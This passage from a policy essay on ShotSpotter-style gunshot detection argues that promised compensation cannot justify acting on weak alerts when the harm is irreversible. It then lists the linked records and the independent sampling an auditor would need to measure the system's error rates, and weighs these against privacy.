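
### Why paying afterwards isn't enough

Perhaps a city could let a system act on weak alerts if the city promised to compensate anyone the system harmed. This is reasonable when money can repair the damage. If a drone breaks a window, for example, the city can pay the owner to replace it.

Compensation fails when no payment can restore what the person lost, such as Williams's year in jail. If a machine kills someone, the payment goes to someone else. Compensation hardly reduces H in the break-even rule, because it mostly changes who bears the financial part of the harm. So a promise to pay can't justify acting on weaker evidence when the harm is permanent.

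Liability can still prevent harm if the fear of paying damages makes people careful, but it works badly when few victims are paid. If only one victim in ten wins damages equal to the harm, whoever is liable pays for only a tenth of the total harm. In 1998, the economists Polinsky and Shavell proposed that courts correct for this by raising damages, so the winner in this example would receive ten times the harm. That might fix the incentive if whoever pays can change the system. In Chicago, taxpayers paid, not the company that set the alert threshold or the officers who acted on the alerts.

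Court cases are also slow. Williams was paid about five and a half years after his arrest. At New York's rate of 940 alerts a month, a system would have sent roughly 62,000 alerts in that time. If it had taken an irreversible action on each one, even a 1% error rate would have harmed about 620 people before the first judgment.

### The records an audit needs

To find a high error rate before it hurts many people, somebody has to be able to measure it while the system is running. An auditor would need six records, linked by one reference number:

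- **Every detection, including those that the software or a reviewer dismissed.** Alerts alone can't reveal real gunfire that somebody threw out.
- **The software's score and version.** With these, the auditor can check whether sounds scored at 90% really are gunfire 90% of the time, and whether an update changed that.
- **The reviewer's decision.** This should include what the reviewer saw and heard, how long they took and whether they overruled the software.
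- **The action that followed.** It should cover who or what started it, any cancellation, and any stop, search or use of force.
- **The outcome, with later corrections.** If detectives find a bullet hole the next morning, somebody should update the record and keep the original entry.
- **A random sample that independent people have checked.** It should include dismissed sounds as well as alerts.

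Existing records fall well short of this. New York's records leave out later confirmations, and thousands of Chicago's have no outcome. To find out how long officers spent on alerts, New York's auditors had to match two sets of records by hand, because one had the arrival times and the other had the closing times.

The independent sample matters most, because the other five records can be complete without showing whether the sounds were gunshots. Dismissed sounds need a separate sample. If checkers listened to 300 of them and found no gunshots, they could be fairly confident that no more than about 1% were real. Even at that rate, a network that dismissed 20 sounds for each alert might be discarding one real gunshot for every five alerts it sent.

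Privacy is the main argument against keeping all the audio, since the microphones can pick up voices. In 2019 New York University's Policing Project reviewed ShotSpotter at the company's request and found the privacy risk relatively limited. It still recommended storing less audio and refusing requests and subpoenas for it, and ShotSpotter says it adopted the recommendations. These are sensible protections for passers-by, but they make it harder for a defendant or an auditor to check the system. A compromise would be to keep the score and decision for every sound, but short recordings only for alerts and a random sample of dismissed sounds. An independent auditor could hold the recordings, so that neither the police nor the company could search them for conversations or choose which ones to delete.
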